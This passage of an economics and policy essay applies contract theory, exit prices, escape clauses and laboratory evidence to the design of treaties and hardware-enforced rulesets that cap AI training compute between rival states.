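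4. If Apple refuses, Corning also pays $30 to the third party, and the two companies bargain over the glass.

Suppose the glass costs $10 to make and the companies would split any surplus equally in bargaining. If its real value is $40, Apple would gain 40 − 22 = $18 by buying and only $15 by bargaining, so it buys. Corning therefore profits from challenging, and Apple's lie costs it 30 − 18 = $12, when honesty would have cost it nothing. If the real value is $32, Apple would gain $10 by buying and $11 by bargaining, so it refuses and Corning has to pay the fine. Corning challenges only when Apple has lied, and Apple has no reason to lie. Once the companies can rely on Apple to report the real value, they can write a contract that depends on it.

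The argument assumes that each side knows the value, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden (2009), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Hold-Up Problem*, found that the mechanism can fail when this is only nearly true. No matter how small the difference in information, the announcements may not be even approximately truthful. For example, if Corning believes the value is $40 but isn't quite sure, and Apple normally tells the truth, an announcement of $32 makes Corning doubt its own estimate. Corning then hesitates to risk the fine, so Apple can get away with lying.

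According to Holden and Malani, renegotiation design survives small doubts somewhat better. Efficient investment is still a possible outcome, though no longer the only one. Laboratory tests suggest that announcement mechanisms perform gradually worse as information becomes less equal. But hostile governments may disagree completely about whether a cyberattack happened, who launched it or what defence it calls for, and a mechanism that depends on shared knowledge would help them little.

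### Can the parties contract on what they cannot describe?

Maskin and Tirole claim that events the parties cannot describe in advance need not do harm, and this claim relies on mechanisms of this kind. Once an invention exists and somebody can describe it, a mechanism in which the parties make announcements gives them a reason to report the invention's gains and costs honestly.

Maskin and Tirole call the result an irrelevance theorem, and its assumptions are fairly demanding:

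- The parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs.
- Their preferences meet a technical condition, which holds for example when an extra dollar is worth the same to a party whatever else happens.
- When two situations give the same payoffs, their relative likelihood does not reveal anything about hidden actions that a party took earlier.

They note that most existing models of incomplete contracts satisfy the last two conditions, and they construct examples that do not. In a later article, *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) stresses how limited the claim is. The theorem implies only that parties who cannot describe the future do no worse than if they could. They may still do worse than with a complete contract, because contracts can be incomplete for other reasons.

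The main objection to the mechanisms is that they rely on outcomes both parties will want to escape. Ilya Segal and, separately, Hart and Moore developed it in 1999. In Segal's model, a buyer and a seller will want to trade one of many possible goods but learn which one only later. A contract that names a particular good will almost certainly name the wrong one, and the parties will then renegotiate to trade the right one and share the gain. As the number of possible goods grows, the best contract they can write becomes hardly better than no contract. Hart and Moore likewise concluded that parties who cannot commit not to renegotiate may be unable to write any contract that protects their investments.

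The dispute is over whether the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole's result shows what the parties could achieve with such a commitment, and the replies show how much they lose without it. An AI agreement may also violate Maskin and Tirole's assumption that the parties can assign probabilities to their payoffs, because negotiators who can't imagine what a future system will do may be unable to estimate the likelihood of different amounts of harm or benefit.

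### Penalties that nobody can call off

All of these contracts break down when both parties would gain by ignoring them. If Corning rejects Apple's single offer, both would gain from a second one, so Corning has no reason to treat the first as final. Once a challenge is decided and a fine is owed to an outsider, the two companies would rather split the money than hand it over. An option contract needs someone to enforce the agreed payment if one party refuses to make it. Holden and Malani observe that parties who could commit to all this could have committed to the original price and would never have needed the mechanism.

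Courts often refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the actual loss, so a contract cannot reliably use a large penalty to deter departures from the procedure. If the penalty goes to the other party, that party has a guaranteed payout and may invest too much. The penalty therefore has to go to an outsider, which brings back the temptation to split it. Holden and Malani imagine a machine full of cash that burns the money if its owner breaks the agreement or if anyone, including a judge, tries to switch the machine off.

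They think a smart contract comes close to such a machine. Apple puts funds in an account that the program controls. If Apple makes a second offer or refuses the default trade, the program sends the money to randomly chosen accounts and publishes their keys, so anyone on the network can take it. Neither company can get it back, and a court would need a majority of the network's computing power or currency to reverse the transfer. If a court ordered Corning to pay Apple compensation of *D*, the program could raise the penalty from 100 to 100 + *D*.

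The companies could still try to hide a renegotiation inside another deal. Suppose they agreed on $23, Apple could have forced the price down to $20, and the next order would normally cost $25. They could honour the first contract and take the $3 difference off the second, setting its price at $22. To prevent this, the program would have to monitor their later trades, bank accounts and messages. Holden and Malani suggest that companies would grant this access because both want the commitment to hold, but they admit that a program cannot monitor employees' in-person conversations.

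They list other weaknesses. Governments could ban such contracts. The penalty works only if the party has enough money to pay it. And a program cannot tell a deliberate breach from a slip, so a manager who accidentally sends a draft of the final offer is stuck with it. Holden and Malani still consider smart contracts a significant improvement on existing tools. (They disclose that both had been consultants to a blockchain start-up, and say that this has no bearing on their argument.)

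Fines would be a weak deterrent between states racing to build powerful AI. A government that expected to dominate its rivals might willingly forfeit any deposit. A hardware ruleset avoids this problem, and it is also harder to undo with a side payment, because the chips enforce the rules regardless of who is paid.

### Promises that outlast governments

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the best-developed argument for such rulesets. Because new rules would need the signatures of all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, a state cannot leave just by announcing it. A state that can make advanced chips by itself can build up a stock without the locks, but this takes time and gives the others a chance to react. At the time of writing, no single state had the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips.

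This persistence could matter most to a strong state that expects to become weak. A military power that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its weapons while they still give it an advantage, because it has no reason to trust a promise that a much stronger rival could later revoke. As in the example of the locks, accepting a decline in relative power is an investment in the agreement that the rival could exploit afterwards. A ruleset that the stronger side cannot rewrite alone makes waiting safer.

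More advanced AI might make commitments last much longer. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds, would make it technically feasible to fix an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because founders die, successors want different things and documents become obscure. Digital systems can store a detailed statement of goals with error correction, and copies of the same AI can keep interpreting and enforcing it. If such an institution faced no serious outside rival, little could dislodge it. The paper argues that this is possible but does not recommend it.

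An agreement that can last so long solves the problem of broken promises almost completely, but it does badly in the comparison of rigid and open caps. At a 3% annual risk, the chance of at least one unforeseen case over a century is about 95%. The rigid cap would then be worth about −138, compared with 41 for the open one. Those figures would be too pessimistic if an institution run by capable AI interpreted its rules sensibly instead of applying a number, as it might. But any mistakes its founders made in the goals themselves would remain.

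### When the lock fails on one side

Most arguments for irrevocable rules assume that the lock binds everyone equally, which Aarne and Petrie doubt. One state might secretly find a flaw in the chips that lets it disable the locks on many of its own machines at once. Its rivals would still be locked in, and if changing the rules required every party to sign, the cheating state could refuse. Under an irrevocable commitment, honest parties could then only try to break their own chips.

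They compare this with an agreement based only on verification, in which the chips report what they have computed but do not restrict what the owner does. A state can leave such an agreement very quickly, but a rival that detects the breach can leave just as quickly, so being first brings only a small advantage.

A simple model makes the comparison more precise. Two powers can keep to an agreement, which is worth 1 to each. If one defects, a race begins, and both get 0 if it ends in catastrophe. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets 0. Let *d* be the probability of catastrophe and *w* the chance that the first to defect wins a race that avoids it. Nobody gains by defecting as long as

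*W* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe at 0.1. Defecting is then worth 1.35 × *w*, where *w* is the first defector's chance of winning, so cooperation holds if *w* is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. If defection only starts an even race, *w* is about 0.5 and defecting is worth about 0.68. If a secret flaw leaves the rival locked in and raises *w* to 0.9, defecting is worth about 1.22 and the agreement is no longer stable.

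The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |

Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/*W*. Their own inequality gives a different bound. If the defector is certain to win, *w* = 1 and the condition becomes *W* × (1 − *d*) < 1, so *d* must exceed 1 − 1/*W*. The two bounds agree only when *W* is 2. When *W* is 1.5, the stated bound is 67% and the correct one is 33%, so the error is on the cautious side. When *W* is 4, the stated bound is 25% and the correct one is 75%, so a reader who relied on the text could think an agreement safe when defection was still tempting. This happens when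 the prize is large, with *W* above 2. The 0.74 figure comes from the inequality itself, so the error does not affect it.

The model also assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is probably unrealistic, because a state would rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0 and their other values stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

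They conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, provided the verified rules would control the dangers. They make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a few hours could win the race or cause a disaster. Detection would then come too late, and a ruleset that prevents the breach would be safer. They did not find this particularly plausible when they wrote. A verification agreement also leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could start an unusually fast and dangerous race. In the model, that extra danger discourages defection but makes the outcome worse if somebody defects anyway.

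The comparison depends heavily on how likely a one-sided flaw is, and nobody can estimate that well for hardware that doesn't yet exist in this form. A flaw would be less damaging if the states could repair it, but Aarne and Petrie point out that if users can decline new versions of the rules, the states cannot force them to install a security patch. Chips that accepted no changes at all would be worse, because any flaw their designers missed would last as long as the chips.

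## The case for binding rules that people can change by a fixed procedure

An irrevocable cap on training runs fails when something unexpected happens. A cap that either bloc can reopen at will may fail even earlier, because nobody will risk investing in it. The intermediate position is to commit at the start to both the rule and the procedure for changing it. A bloc that wants a different cap then has to collect the required signatures, wait a set time or pay a set price. It can't haggle over these requirements during a crisis, because the parties settled them before anyone knew who would want the change.

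Many constitutions let people amend most articles, but only by a procedure harder than ordinary lawmaking. Option contracts and renegotiation design also fix in advance how the parties will bargain, but they need somebody who can verify delivery and enforce payment, which rival blocs don't have. A price for leaving requires less verification and enforcement.

### A price for leaving

In the invented example, lifting the cap in an unforeseen emergency raises the blocs' joint value from −150 to 40, a gain of 190, or 95 for each bloc if they share it equally. Suppose also that in ordinary times a bloc could gain 30 by leaving without good reason, for instance by building a lead while its rival still keeps to the cap.

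Now suppose the agreement lets either bloc free its own chips at any time by paying the other a fixed price. At a price of 20, a bloc would still come out 10 ahead by leaving in ordinary times, and at 120 it would not leave even in the emergency. At 50, a bloc that leaves in ordinary times loses 20 on balance, while one that leaves in the emergency still gains 45. Any price between 30 and 95 makes leaving worthwhile only in the emergency, so neither a judge nor a sensor has to establish whether the emergency is real.

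Because the threat to leave in ordinary times is no longer credible, both blocs can safely pay for locks and other investments. The expected value of the agreement is then 100 − 60*q*, where *q* is the chance of an unforeseen case. Neither the rigid cap nor the open one could reach that value.

| Chance of an unforeseen case | Rigid cap | Cap open at any time | Exit for a price paid to the other bloc | Exit for a price of 50 that neither bloc receives |
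|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 67 | 94 | 89 |
| 30% | 25 | 61 | 82 | 67 |

The last column matters because a payment between the blocs gives the one that stands to receive 50 a reason to refuse a free amendment and wait for its rival to pay. Sending the money to an outsider or destroying it removes that reason, but each justified exit then costs the blocs another 50 between them. Their expected value falls to 100 − 110*q*, which is still higher than under the rigid cap at every *q* above zero, but higher than under the open cap only when *q* is below about 0.38.

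States would also have to deposit the money in advance, since no court could collect it from them afterwards.

### Where the price stops working

A bloc may expect to gain far more than 30 from leaving wrongly. Suppose it believes that a lead in AI is worth 150. A price below 150 will not stop it from leaving, but any price above 95 also keeps both blocs locked in during a real emergency. The parties then have to choose between a cap that an ambitious government can buy its way out of and one that is rigid in practice.

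Even modest temptations cause trouble if the parties don't know how large they will be when they set the price of leaving. Suppose a real emergency may make leaving worth 40, 95 or 150 to a bloc, a false pretext may make it worth 10, 30 or 60, and only that bloc knows which case it is in. At a price of 50, the bloc stays in the mildest emergency but leaves on the most profitable pretext. Raising the price to 65 stops every exit on a pretext but still prevents exit in the mildest emergency. Lowering it to 35 allows every justified exit but also allows exit on the most profitable pretext.

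A different problem arises when both blocs want the cap lifted. If either leaves, trains the larger model and builds the defence, the defence protects both. Each would gain 95, but only the bloc that leaves pays, so each would rather wait for the other. Suppose each must decide without knowing the other's choice, and both reason alike. In equilibrium each pays with probability 1 − *P*/95, where *P* is the price, because the other then does equally well by paying or waiting. The chance that nobody pays is (*P*/95)², which is about 11% at a price of 31, 28% at 50 and 71% at 80.

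A price just above 30 therefore best discourages this waiting, but it leaves little margin if temptations turn out larger than expected. The blocs could instead charge nothing for a change that both sign and charge the price only when one bloc acts alone. That helps if the price goes to an outsider, but if it goes to the rival, the rival may still withhold its signature in the hope of collecting.

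### How much freedom to allow when needs are private

When no price is available, the parties can only forbid some choices and permit others. Citizens, for instance, can't usefully fine their own government for overspending, because they would be fining themselves. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best set of choices to permit when only one side knows how urgent its needs are. Their main case is a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. They also apply the mathematics to a constitution that limits government spending, which is closer to a cap on computation.

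In that version, citizens value public spending *g* and private consumption *c* at

*θU*(*g*) + *W*(*c*),

where *θ* measures how badly the country needs public spending this year. *U* and *W* are functions that rise with spending, each by less and less. The government aims instead to maximise

*θU*(*g*)/*β* + *W*(*c*),

with *β* below 1, so it wants more public spending than the citizens do at every level of need. At a *β* of 0.8 it gives spending 25% more weight than they would, and at 0.5 it gives it twice the weight. The government observes *θ* and the citizens don't. If an outsider could verify *θ*, the constitution could simply state the right amount for each value.

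Amador and colleagues show that, under a condition on how needs vary, the best constitution lets the government choose freely up to a cap. Let *θ*ₚ be the level of need at which the cap begins to bind. Unless the cap has to bind in every case, it satisfies

*θ*ₚ/*β* = the average *θ* among all cases where *θ* is at least *θ*ₚ.

The cap equals what citizens would choose for the average of the cases in which it binds. It is too loose for the mildest of those cases and too tight for the most serious.

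Suppose that *θ* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The formula then gives the following limits:

| *β* | Level of need at which the cap begins to bind | Share of cases in which it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |

A more biased government gets a tighter cap. At a *β* of 0.5 or less it gets no freedom, because its choices are too poor a guide to the country's needs. With a *β* of 0.8, the cap suits a need of 1.25, and a government facing the worst case of 1.5 must keep to the same cap.

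The condition is that the probability density must not fall too steeply as needs grow. For needs below *θ*ₚ, a 1% increase in need may reduce the density by at most about (2 − *β*)/(1 − *β*) per cent, which is 6% when *β* is 0.8 and 3% when it is 0.5. If the density falls faster, citizens can do better than a plain cap by also banning a band of spending below it. Governments that would have spent an amount inside the band then have to move to one of its edges. Where the density falls steeply, most of them would have been near the lower edge, so more of them cut spending than raise it.

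This condition holds for many smooth distributions, and for almost any distribution if the bias is small. It may well fail for AI emergencies. If long quiet periods are interrupted by rare disasters, needs cluster at two levels with little in between, so the density drops sharply after the first cluster.

Wasteful penalties may also have a place in that world. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected two of the original results. They showed that when there are only two levels of need, the best contract can include money burning, a loss that benefits nobody. It can also impose such a loss on whoever reports the greatest need, even when needs vary continuously. In *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, Ambrus and Egorov apply the same model to savings accounts and find that charges for early withdrawal can be part of the best contract.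 These charges closely resemble the exit price that neither bloc receives.

Another option is to let the side that sets the limits pay to check the other side's claim, as Halac and Yared propose in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The better-informed side does as it likes below the threshold, and if it needs much more, it can ask for a check and then take whatever action the facts justify. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, interpret world trade rules in this way, since governments may set any tariff below a negotiated ceiling but must prove their case to exceed it. For a cap on training runs, the check might require evidence that the malicious software is inside the other bloc's power stations. That evidence would have to convince a suspicious rival within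 days, which would make the check much more expensive.

*Contracting with Endogenously Incomplete Commitment* links escape clauses to gaps in contracts. In its model, one side can write fewer contracts than there are kinds of partner, so some partners get terms that don't fit. An escape clause lets such a partner leave under stated conditions and receive a new offer. The best clause balances the better fit of that offer against the inefficiency that the prospect of leaving causes beforehand.

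None of these models describes two armed rivals. In the constitutional model, citizens set the rule and bear its consequences, while the government only obeys it. Each bloc would do all three. The rule's structure carries over most easily. It allows free choice within a safe range and requires a demanding procedure to go above it.

### A ruleset that several governments can update

Hardware could enforce such a procedure without a court. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions pass through this processor, which can check them against the ruleset and stop the AI chip if it breaks a rule. If someone cuts into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip. The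 chip's owner or a group of states could control the ruleset. The designers want people to be able to update the rules because fixed ones would soon be outdated.

Aarne and Petrie describe how a group of states might update the rules. In their basic configuration, every approver has to sign each change, and each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers can't all agree on a new version, a fraction of them can extend the current one. Aarne and Petrie also discuss several alternatives. Each part of the procedure prevents a particular failure, but most parts make another failure possible.

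### Signatures from every approver

A cryptographic signature is a number that a government computes from an update's exact contents, using a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge it or reuse it for a different update. The manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.

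*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, sets out the check as a short program. The processor computes a hash of the new software, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then tests the signatures against the stored keys, skipping those from unknown signers or from signers it has already counted. It accepts the update once it finds the required number of valid signatures. In the basic configuration, all the known signers must sign.

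Requiring every approver to agree to a change prevents any one government from rewriting the rules to serve its own politics, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules can become. If three blocs want a lower cap and a fourth thinks the danger is exaggerated, the cap stays where it is. Aarne and Petrie note that a larger group is better protected against abuse but takes longer to decide and is likely to include someone more tolerant of risk. Small states might have little reason to join an agreement run by a few powers, so they could share one approver's seat.

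In the attack on power grids, the governments want to loosen a rule, and every approver must agree, so the most cautious one decides. Unanimity favours whatever rule is already in force, so the original cap matters more than the people who set it may expect. Much also depends on what happens when the current rules run out.

### Rules that expire

Suppose both blocs sign a stricter cap but one never installs it. Its chips would keep enforcing the old limit while its rival obeyed the new one. To prevent this, each version of the rules has an expiry date, and a clock in the device tracks it. After that date, the chip stops working until its owner installs the latest version. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the first versions, when engineers are still finding bugs, and longer ones later. If AI starts to develop very quickly, the approvers could shorten them again.

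The states could instead have each other's chips report which version they are running and threaten retaliation against any state that is behind. Aarne and Petrie point out that states could cheat under this arrangement. If owners can reinstall old versions, a state can report that it has updated and then reinstall the old one. If they can't, a state can delay its own update until its rivals have updated, and for a while it alone can break the new rules.

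The usual protection against going back to older software is a counter that stores the lowest version number a chip will accept and can only increase. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) recommends raising this counter in the factory before new chips go on sale, and again whenever engineers fix a flaw in the software.

Expiry can also work through a licence, a signed permit that the chip needs to keep working and that names the oldest version it may run. Operators can deliver a licence without an internet connection, either by hand or through a data diode, a one-way link, so no secrets leave the building. If licences last three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to that long. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make more work for every data centre.

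The larger drawback of expiry is that everything shuts down if the approvers fail to agree. An approver can wait until the expiry date is near and demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if that approver has secretly learned to disable the locks on its own chips, because it could then shut down everyone else's chips by withholding its signature.

### Extending the current rules

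To remove this leverage, the basic configuration lets some of the approvers extend the current version. But the fewer signatures an extension needs, the easier it is to abuse. A state could join the others in signing a stricter ruleset, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and run some data centres on the old rules. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

The number required for an extension determines both how many states could extend the rules in secret and how many could block an extension by refusing to sign:

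| Approvers | Signatures needed, and so the number who could extend secretly | Number who could block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

The number of approvers needed to pass a decision and the number needed to block one always add up to one more than the total, so reducing one danger increases the other. If three of five approvers must sign, no two can force a decision through or block one. Aarne and Petrie observe that with three approvers and a majority rule, two can gang up on the third. Two blocs are in the worst position, because one government acting alone can secretly extend the old rules if one signature is enough, or hold up everyone's chips if both are required.

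Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences. Chips could report to other states which version they run, but a government can move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Each approver could instead keep its private key in its own guarantee processor, which numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of that device to further research. It looks particularly valuable for an agreement between two blocs, because it would make a secret extension impossible and would not give either side a stronger veto.

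### What happens at expiry

If the approvers agree on neither a new version nor an extension, the simplest outcome is lockdown, in which the chips stop working. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this, since AI development would then continue only while every major power consented. Lockdown would be easier to accept if engineers could separate research chips from those that run finished AI systems in hospitals and elsewhere, and apply the veto only to research.

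The alternative is a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of restrictive rules that the chip falls back to. A chip might always allow any computation in a small cluster with slow connections to the outside, and always run models that certain authorities have once approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The baseline prevents a government from censoring small-scale computing, and it weakens the hostage-taker, because the worst they can do is force a return to the baseline. If the baseline covered most uses apart from research, the states might not need an extension procedure.

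The baseline is difficult to set because a generous one leaves dangerous work outside the agreement and a very strict one hardly differs from lockdown. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that a permanent fallback can't easily be repaired. Engineers can fix a security hole in it only on machines whose owners cooperate, and the owners most likely to exploit the hole are the least likely to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of the hardware to lack a baseline because it would be very hard to build.

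### Majority voting

The approvers could also give up unanimity and accept any change that *k* out of *n* votes support. Different states could hold different numbers of votes, and a few large companies might bargain for a vote. No single government could then block a stricter cap or demand concessions in return for its approval.

A majority could also use rule changes against a member, for example by slowing down the type of chip that one country mainly uses, or by threatening to do so until a leading developer shares its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block any change, which brings back the veto. When a change needs *k* of *n* votes, they put the number needed to block it at *n* − *k*, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. If a change needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it, because with only three the other seven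 can still pass it.

States that can't tell whether they will be in the majority or the minority might accept voting anyway, because it protects them against a single power that becomes too strong.

The threshold can vary with the type of change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a number within an agreed range. This resembles the rule that Amador and colleagues derived, which allows more freedom inside a limit than beyond it. An update can also change the list of signers or the number of votes required, which lets the agreement admit a new power. The majority needed for an ordinary update must therefore not be enough to change the voting rules. Otherwise seven signers out of ten could permanently remove the other three.

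### Ratchets and rules about future rules

A ratchet here is a requirement that later versions of the rules may only become more permissive. (The version counter that stops owners from reinstalling old software is also one-way, but it has nothing to do with how strict the rules are.) The states can create this ratchet by never forcing anyone to update, since owners will then install only the changes that give them more freedom. The ratchet protects owners from a future government that wants to add abusive restrictions, such as compulsory reporting to a foreign capital.

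Under a ratchet, nobody can tighten a rule when new evidence shows a danger, and nobody can make owners install a repair. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could make sense after a serious accident. If the accident convinced everyone that advanced AI was dangerous but left the extent of the danger unclear, the first ruleset could ban all large computations, and later versions could permit particular types as researchers showed them to be safe. Better algorithms would gradually undermine this scheme, as they would any fixed cap on operations.

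A ratchet is one example of a rule about future rules. In principle the approvers could also forbid any later version that favours one state over another, which would make majority voting far less threatening. Such a ban would be hard to write. A chip can compare two numbers and detect that a cap has gone up, but it would need a technical definition of unfairness to reject a discriminatory update, and nobody has one. Even a well-defined ban would have to be stored in a part of the software that no later update can change, so an error in it would be permanent.

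### The emergency, step by step

Suppose the two blocs are the only approvers, both must sign every change or extension, and the current ruleset has 40 days left when the attack on power grids and hospitals begins.

The blocs can't get around the cap by splitting the larger training run into smaller ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a counting scheme that would hold back data from outside the system, so that nobody can feed the result of one run into the next as if it were new material. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months between runs, a model that needs ten times as many operations would take more than two years, so the governments have to change the rule to train it sooner.

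1. The governments agree on the change. They must decide how far to raise the cap, for which machines and for how long. This is ordinary diplomacy, and neither government needs to believe that the other is honest in general, only that this change is in its own interest.
2. Engineers write the new version. If the original agreement provided for adjusting the cap within a range, they change one number. If it didn't, they have to modify the software that enforces the cap, which takes longer and is more likely to introduce a flaw.
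3. Each bloc inspects and tests the file separately. It has to make sure that the file raises the cap and does nothing else, since a hidden instruction could disable its own chips. Under attack, both will feel pressure to cut this step short.
4. Both governments sign the same file with their private keys. If one tests a slightly different copy, the fingerprints won't match and the chips will reject the update.
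5. Operators bring the signed file to the data centres. Each guarantee processor checks the two signatures and the version number, installs the file and starts to enforce the new cap.
6. The larger training run begins, unless the agreement also imposes a time lock, in which case everyone waits for the delay to pass.

Signing and checking take far less time than the negotiation, the tests and the training. That doesn't show that people could complete the whole sequence fast enough.

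The blocs also need to plan how the exception ends. The update can set its own lifetime, so they might let the higher cap run for 60 days. When the update expires, the chips lock down unless both governments sign another version, and the owners can't return to the old one because the version counter has gone up. Either government could then demand something in return for its signature. The blocs could avoid this by signing two files on the first day, one that raises the cap for 60 days and a successor that restores the old limit. Aarne and Petrie do not discuss temporary exceptions, but their procedure allows them.

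The sequence depends on both governments wanting the change. If only one bloc comes under attack and the other suspects a pretext, the second bloc withholds its signature and the cap stays. The first bloc can retaliate by refusing to extend the current rules, and after 40 days every chip on both sides stops, possibly including those that hospitals rely on. That threat might force an agreement, but it might also lead each side to start breaking its own locks. If one signature were enough for an extension, the threat would disappear, but the rival would face no pressure to agree and could keep the old cap in force indefinitely.

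An exit price would give the attacked bloc another option. Both blocs would deposit money with an escrow agent they both trust, and the chips would store the agent's public key alongside the governments' keys. A bloc that gave up its deposit would receive the agent's signature in place of its rival's, valid for a temporary higher cap on its own machines. This arrangement is not part of the published design. It would weaken the lock against a very ambitious government and give the agent a power that both sides would want to control. But if both blocs' temptations were moderate, it would replace a dangerous standoff with a known cost.

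### What engineers can build in 2026

The amendment procedure is the part closest to existing technology. Phones and other consumer devices already reject software that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and counters that block old versions are common. Requiring several signatures instead of one takes a few extra lines of code.

Counting operations reliably and resisting a determined owner are much harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use are rated deployable now. On-chip counting of operations is only at the third level, meaning it is technically plausible but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari finds that the mechanisms international agreements need most are the least mature.

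Ansari compares three designs for counting:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks could be spread across the chip, each able to switch off some essential function. At 40,000 transistors per block and 10,000 blocks, they would take up about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. But each block would lie exposed on the chip's surface.
- A single guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, as in the ruleset proposal, is easier to protect. If it fails, though, the whole system fails, and no published study has measured how much it would slow the chip down.
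- The H100 already contains counters that track operations, so using them would be cheapest. Their designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's own software, so they offer the weakest protection against cheating.

The enclosure is also unfinished. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted only four devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state, and they would have to be modified to handle the heat from AI chips. Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't require perfect protection. As with the seals that nuclear inspectors use, it may be enough that tampering leaves traces that somebody will find. This standard is reasonable for an agreement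 based on verification but weaker for a ruleset, because traces found a month later don't stop a forbidden training run.

Estimates of the time required vary with what they cover. The companion report outlines a project costing between $10 million and $100 million, and its figures for the separate tasks add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. If the parts fit easily onto existing hardware, a first deployment could follow in two to four years. Ansari cites an older estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. Counting from the spring of 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. The longer estimate is the relevant one for a ruleset between blocs, which would control little while most AI chips in use lack the locks.

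Ansari warns that this delay may last about as long as the opportunity to require the locks. A handful of governments could require them today because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, but that becomes harder as other countries build their own factories. Adapting the counters and processors already in current chips could produce a simpler first version sooner, but two blocs that distrust each other would have the least reason to rely on it.

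## What experiments show about rigid, flexible and automatically enforced contracts

Advocates of flexible contracts usually assume that the parties will still perform properly after settling the open terms, while advocates of binding contracts assume that people respond to fixed terms and penalties as the models predict. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying volunteers to trade under different contracts, and one group of researchers tested automatic enforcement on borrowers in Uganda.

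### What each side feels entitled to

In 2008 Hart and Moore proposed that flexibility has a drawback unrelated to hold-up. In their theory, a contract agreed under competitive conditions shapes what each side later feels entitled to. Neither side expects a result that the contract rules out, but if it permits several, each may expect the one that suits it best, and at least one side will be disappointed. A disappointed party "shades", meaning it does what the contract literally requires but withholds the care and goodwill that no court could enforce.

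Suppose a builder's contract lets the client choose a price from $10,000 to $14,000 once the work has begun. If the client pays $11,000, the builder may be annoyed and may finish the job carelessly. If the contract had fixed the price at $11,000, he would have had no higher figure to compare it with. The fixed price avoids this resentment but can't rise if the job turns out to cost $12,000.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory in the laboratory, and they express a seller's resentment as

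*θ* × (*r* − *p*),

where *r* is the price she feels entitled to, *p* is the lower price she gets, and *θ* measures how strongly she minds the difference. They assume that shading removes the resentment completely. In the experiment, shading costs the seller 5 points, so she shades if the resentment is worth more than 5, or in other words if the price is below *r* − 5/*θ*. A seller who feels entitled to 80 and has a *θ* of 0.2 therefore does normal work for any price above 55. Under a fixed price, *p* and *r* are the same, and she has no reason to shade.

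### Fixed prices against price ranges

A full session had 14 buyers and 14 sellers, who traded for 15 periods. In each period the computer formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers, which made it hard for anyone to build a reputation. Each buyer wanted one unit and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete.

A period went as follows:

1. Each buyer chose a rigid contract with a single price, or a flexible one with a price range that went up to 140.
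2. The two sellers competed for the contract in an auction. The price started at 35 and rose until one of them accepted. This set the fixed price in a rigid contract and the bottom of the range in a flexible one.
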